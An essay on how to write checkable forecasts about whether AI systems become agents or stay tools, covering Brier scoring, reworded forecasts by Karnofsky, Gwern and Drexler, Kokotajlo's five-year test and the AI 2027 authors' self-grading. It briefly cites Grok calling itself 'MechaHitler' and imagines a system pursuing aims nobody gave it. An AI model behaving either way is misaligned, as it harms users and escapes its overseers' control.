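Forecasters check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who can see everything that will happen but can't read the question writer's mind. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what any of it means. "Will people prefer agents to tools by the end of 2026?" fails because she would have to ask which people the writer meant, what counts as an agent, and whether leaving a default setting alone counts as preferring it.

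A question can name a product, a behaviour and a date and still be too ambiguous to resolve. One example is "Will Claude Code run commands without asking the user, by default, on 1 September 2026?" By that date Anthropic had made auto mode the default on most, but not all, individual and team plans, so the clairvoyant would have to ask which plan the question meant.

Vague forecasts make it easy for forecasters to avoid admitting they were wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe two common defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Everyone in this debate can use the second defence, which may turn out to be true but can't be scored because nobody set a date.

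Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky later helped to lead, notes that people can still score a vague forecast if all reasonable interpretations of it are true, or all are false. No forecast in the table of verdicts meets this condition, because its verdict changes with the sense of "agent". The foundation adds that making a long-range forecast precise can take much skill and effort, which is a fair excuse for people who were writing essays and emails rather than competing in a forecasting tournament.

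### What a full question contains

A checkable question about agents needs a defined class of systems and a test for "agent" that a stranger could apply. It needs a stated alternative to compare agents with, since Gwern and Drexler compare them with different ones. It also needs a metric, a threshold, a date, a data source, a rule for borderline cases, a judge, and the forecaster's probability.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built a system that uses language models to write and resolve forecasting questions (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Their checklist includes many of the same points, such as defined terms, dates, thresholds and loopholes. It also includes a check for whether ten readers would agree on the answer, which is useful here because the handful of people who answered Ben_West in 2023 didn't agree.

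Without a probability, a scorer can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Yet forecasters leave it out more often than anything else, perhaps because it seems to add little once the wording is clear. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on context. Karnofsky's "default picture" could likewise mean 55 per cent or 95.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone in 2016 gave an 80 per cent chance that the leading AI system of 2026 would be an agent. A judge who counts any model run in a loop with tools as an agent would say the event happened, and the forecast would score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. A judge who requires good evidence of lasting internal goals would say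 it didn't, and the forecast would score 0.8², or 0.64. A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the 80 per cent forecast beats it only under the first judge's definition.

The vague wording also changes what the forecaster should say. She might know exactly what companies will build, but not which judge she'll get. If *q* is the chance of getting the lenient judge, who counts loops, and *p* is her forecast, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. Her score therefore measures how well she predicts which judge she'll get rather than how much she knows about AI.

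A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even when the question is well worded, because forecasts of 80 per cent should fail one time in five. Tetlock and colleagues describe a tournament, sponsored by American intelligence agencies from 2011, in which teams accumulated Brier scores over more than 200 questions. The tool-versus-agent debate has produced only about a dozen claims, nearly all without probabilities, so scoring them could not have shown who was the better forecaster in general.

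### Three forecasts rewritten

The three questions below stay as close as possible to what each forecaster meant. Anyone writing them now knows what companies went on to build, so they show what the forecasters could have written but don't fairly test their foresight. The same judges would resolve all three questions, for example three people both sides had accepted beforehand.

| Part of the question | Karnofsky: the first AGI will be a tool | Gwern: people will prefer agents | Drexler: narrow services will win out |
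|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The first system that can work out how to do nearly any job as well as an expert | Coding products that let users choose whether to approve each action | AI products on sale to businesses |
| Key test | A tool displays results and takes no action beyond a fixed list of safe look-ups | An agent runs a whole session without a person approving any step | A narrow service works in only one field |
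| Comparator | The same system carrying out its own plans | The same product with approval switched on | All general-purpose AI products |
| Metric and threshold | The developer and its customers use the system only as a tool for 90 days | Over half of sessions run without approval, among people who have tried both, if agents succeed within ten percentage points as often | Narrow services earn over half of the revenue |
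| Date | 90 days after such a system first exists; void if there is none by the end of 2040 | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Data source | Usage logs that an outside auditor has checked | Usage logs and a comparison on the same tasks | Company accounts broken down by product |
| Borderline rule | A model that people use in both ways is not a tool | A classifier's check is not a person's approval | A general model inside a single-purpose product counts as narrow |
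| Probability | About 99 per cent | None given | None given |

Karnofsky's question isn't due to resolve yet. The 99 per cent probability comes from Tallinn's summary of his position in 2011, which Karnofsky said might be close enough. It will score 0.0001 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0.9801, almost the worst possible score, if it turns out to be no.

Present evidence suggests that the first AGI won't go through a period of only answering questions. Sumner ran the Bun rewrite on a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't released, so that model was editing files inside the company before the public could use it. If the first AGI arrives in the same way, it will have acted almost from the start. A judge would need good information about how companies use a model before release.

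The result depends heavily on the rule for borderline cases. If a model that people use as both a tool and an agent counted as a tool, Karnofsky would very probably win, because hardly any developer would build an AGI and never let it simply answer a question. He might have preferred that rule, since he argued that most software could run either way. But the result would then be almost no evidence of whether people let the system act, which was what he and Tallinn were arguing about.

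**Gwern's** question would have resolved as no at the start of 2026. Even among the most experienced users of Claude Code, only a little over 40 per cent of sessions had every action approved automatically. This is harsher than the "borne out" he got for software work, because that verdict was for predicting the direction of change and this question sets a threshold. By the end of December the answer for Claude Code is probably yes, since auto mode is now the default for most users and the classifier's check doesn't count as a person's approval.

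But two figures that a judge would need are missing. The first is how many people tried both settings and then kept auto mode, because staying with a default is only weak evidence of a preference. The second is the success rate on the same tasks with and without approval, which would show whether Gwern's exception for agents that are "considerably worse" applies. The ten-point margin is one way to quantify that exception. If the agents fell short by more than ten points, the question would be void rather than a loss for Gwern.

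Drexler's question is unresolved because the accounts needed to answer it don't exist in a usable form. A company's total revenue doesn't show how much customers paid for help in one field. Suppose a travel company earns $100 from an assistant that only books trips, and pays $30 of it to the developer of the general model inside. A careless scorer would count the $30 twice, once within the $100 for narrow services and again for general ones. The question should count only what the final customer pays, which here is $100 for narrow services.

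Drexler's supporters and critics could agree on every sale and still give opposite answers, depending on which products they compared narrow services with. If narrow services only had to beat agents with long-range aims of their own, they would win easily because they would have little competition. Against all general-purpose products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, they would probably lose, though the rule about single-purpose products makes that less certain.

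### How a seller could settle the question by renaming things

Suppose Gwern's forecast had been worded "By the end of 2026, at least half of the products in a leading business-software catalogue will be AI agents." A company sells ten products, and in only one of them does a model choose its next step. The marketing department then renames five of the others as agents, so an invoice script becomes Collections Agent. The catalogue now lists six of the ten products as agents, and the forecast comes true even though the software hasn't changed.

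A survey of buyers wouldn't fix this, because many buyers learned what to call their products from the same catalogue. Renaming can help the tool side just as easily. The forecast "The leading AI company will describe its models as tools" would come true because of OpenAI's recent marketing, whatever its agents do.

The answer to a well-written question should not depend on what sellers call their products. One way to ensure this is to give judges records of a random sample of sessions, with the product names removed, and ask whether the sessions meet the loop definition. Collections Agent would fail this test despite its name.

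### Kokotajlo's five-year test

Kokotajlo was the only person replying to Ben_West who described in advance what would prove him wrong. He wrote on 10 April 2023 and allowed five years, so the deadline is 10 April 2028. He would consider himself "very wrong and very surprised" if four things were all true by then.

One condition is that the leading systems are still "basically autocomplete". Most judges would probably say this doesn't hold, because autocomplete suggests pure prediction, and training on outcomes has taken these models well beyond that. A judge who read the phrase literally could disagree, since the models still write one piece of text at a time.

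They would also have to be incapable of long series of actions "with humans out of the loop", and this condition clearly fails. He didn't say how long a series has to be, but the copies of Claude at Bun saved thousands of batches of changes without anyone approving each one, and that is a long series by any reasonable standard.

His condition that the systems can't learn online is harder to judge. In the strict sense, online learning means that a model's weights change as it works. The weights of leading systems normally don't, so on this reading the condition still holds, and it is the part of his statement that has fared worst so far. In a looser sense, a system that keeps notes and reads them the next day has learned something.

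Finally, the lack of progress must have had "nothing to do with" people coordinating to slow down agentic AI. This condition fails the clairvoyance test because even someone who saw every meeting and training run couldn't fully determine what companies would have built without the coordination.

Kokotajlo joined his conditions for being very wrong with "and", so all of them must hold. The systems already take long series of actions, so he can hardly end up very wrong by his own test unless they lose that ability within 18 months. If he had written "or", the lack of online learning alone could count against him today.

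The "and" also made the test lenient, because he would fail only if all four conditions held. If each had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold one time in sixteen. The true chance was higher because the conditions aren't really independent, since a system that is still autocomplete is also unlikely to manage long tasks. But he was always likely to pass, so passing deserves only modest credit. It also doesn't show that his positive claim was right. He claimed that development was heading towards "pretty much exactly" the kind of AGI that had worried MIRI, but he gave no conditions under which that would count as true.

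### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

Kokotajlo later made many more specific forecasts. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might progress up to the end of 2027. In a 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working out a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

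Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own grades for the AI 2027 scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion.

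Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. To keep computing power from dominating, they averaged over categories and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their reason for preferring categories is sensible, but an averaging rule fixed in April 2025 would have removed the choice.

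The prediction for coding time horizons had two versions, and the originally published graph contained an error. Real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model. If forecasters are scored on what they published, 0.66 is the right figure, while 1.04 is the right one for judging the model behind the graph. The grading reports both, which is better than picking one.

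Their predictions about agents were mostly in words, and these are much harder to check. The scenario predicted that advertisements for computer-using agents would emphasise the term "personal assistant", and that the agents would struggle to get widespread usage. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct. Their evidence about the advertising is the release page for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which showed it booking a trip, but that page shows only how one seller presented one product. The scenario gave no threshold for "widespread", so a different judge could have marked the usage prediction correct or incorrect.

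The scenario also said that coding AIs would "increasingly look like autonomous agents rather than mere assistants", taking instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this fairly accurate, citing Claude Code's run-rate revenue of over $500 million and a more than tenfold rise in usage within three months. These figures show that the product was popular, but people can pay for a coding assistant and still approve its every step. Data on those approvals would have been better evidence of autonomy. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see especially heavy use through Slack or Teams, but decided that "the spirit of the prediction is correct". It probably was, but they were deciding the spirit of a prediction they had made themselves.

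The forecasters were fairly hard on themselves elsewhere. Their scenario predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as Sydney, and they listed as a possible counterexample the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Their rule for borderline cases excluded anything a user had deliberately prompted, but it didn't cover behaviour that was partly prompted and partly the model's own, as Grok's was.

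They also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project says their starting estimate was too high because they wrote the scenario before METR published its trial, which found that AI coding tools slowed programmers down. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the low score comes mostly from correcting that starting estimate rather than from slow growth since. A question with a date, a number and a judge can still be hard to resolve if nobody measured the starting point properly.

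Nobody has a good measurement of alignment either. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* wrote that "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement", and that people can't grade it until something goes seriously wrong.

### Can anyone measure "tool-like"?

People had the same argument about tools in 2023, in the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post on long tasks and wanting. One reader asked him for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered some. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs would write novels at least as good as a random one from a typical American bookshop, according to raters who didn't know which was which. If that happened, the reader was 85 per cent sure that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, so the chance of both was about 60 per cent.

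Blinded raters can compare novels, but the reader admitted having no definition of "tool-like" that Soares would accept. Another commenter objected that this was almost the whole disagreement. The commenter thought defining the term would take substantial scientific progress, and compared the problem to explaining what separates living things from other matter. On this view, people who demand a precise question too early get a confused answer and may think they have settled something.

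The objection is strong against any forecast about internal goals, because researchers disagree about what existing measures of goal-directedness show, and none of those measures could serve as a resolution rule yet. It is much weaker against forecasts about how systems act. For example, we can count the commands a program ran without approval even if we have no theory of what it means for a program to want something.

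The reader who made the predictions answered that a bet doesn't need a scientific definition. People could judge the outcome, leave doubtful cases unresolved, and perhaps poll a sample of AI researchers on how much a system seems to want things. This would work for a bet, but the poll would measure only what researchers believe, and in April 2023 Addison and Habryka would have rated the same chatbots quite differently.

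Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest a more careful way to use opinions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They would randomly split very accurate forecasters into separate teams and have each team predict the other's median judgment. The teams would learn within days how well they had done, even on questions that won't resolve for decades or can't be resolved at all. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this method has no objective truth to check against, and they advise treating its results warily. Two teams could agree closely about a system's goals because both had read the same mistaken paper.

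Another approach is to replace one vague question with several narrower ones. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that questions have to be "micro" for people to resolve them rigorously, and proposes clustering them to address a big question. Karger and colleagues add that each question in a cluster should be closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other questions, so that each contributes something new.

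A precise question can still be irrelevant. *2025 in AI predictions* graded Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false", though AI's uneven abilities made the claim difficult to evaluate. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet on AGI by the end of 2025 and defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) as competently as he could. His forecast was graded false. Taelin's definition is far easier to check, but many people wouldn't call an algorithm AGI for meeting it.

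People can also agree on a measurement and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect the same benchmark scores as everyone else but expect human-level AI to take longer, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which are closer to what people mean by agency. Scores on one adaptability test had a 0.95 correlation with SWE-bench results. That makes the test a simple way to predict a coding score, but the correlation doesn't show that either test measures goals.

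A cluster of questions can still put limits on a vague forecast. For "advanced AI will be an agent", the lenient question might be whether the leading system carries out a series of actions that nobody approves one by one. The strict question might be whether, after its task ends, the system keeps pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, using different means in different situations. At the end of 2026, the answer to the lenient question is yes, but there is no good evidence for a yes to the strict one. So the forecast stays open, but only between those limits. If both answers were yes in some later year, people could stop arguing about the definition, because hardly any reasonable meaning of "agent" would make the forecast false.
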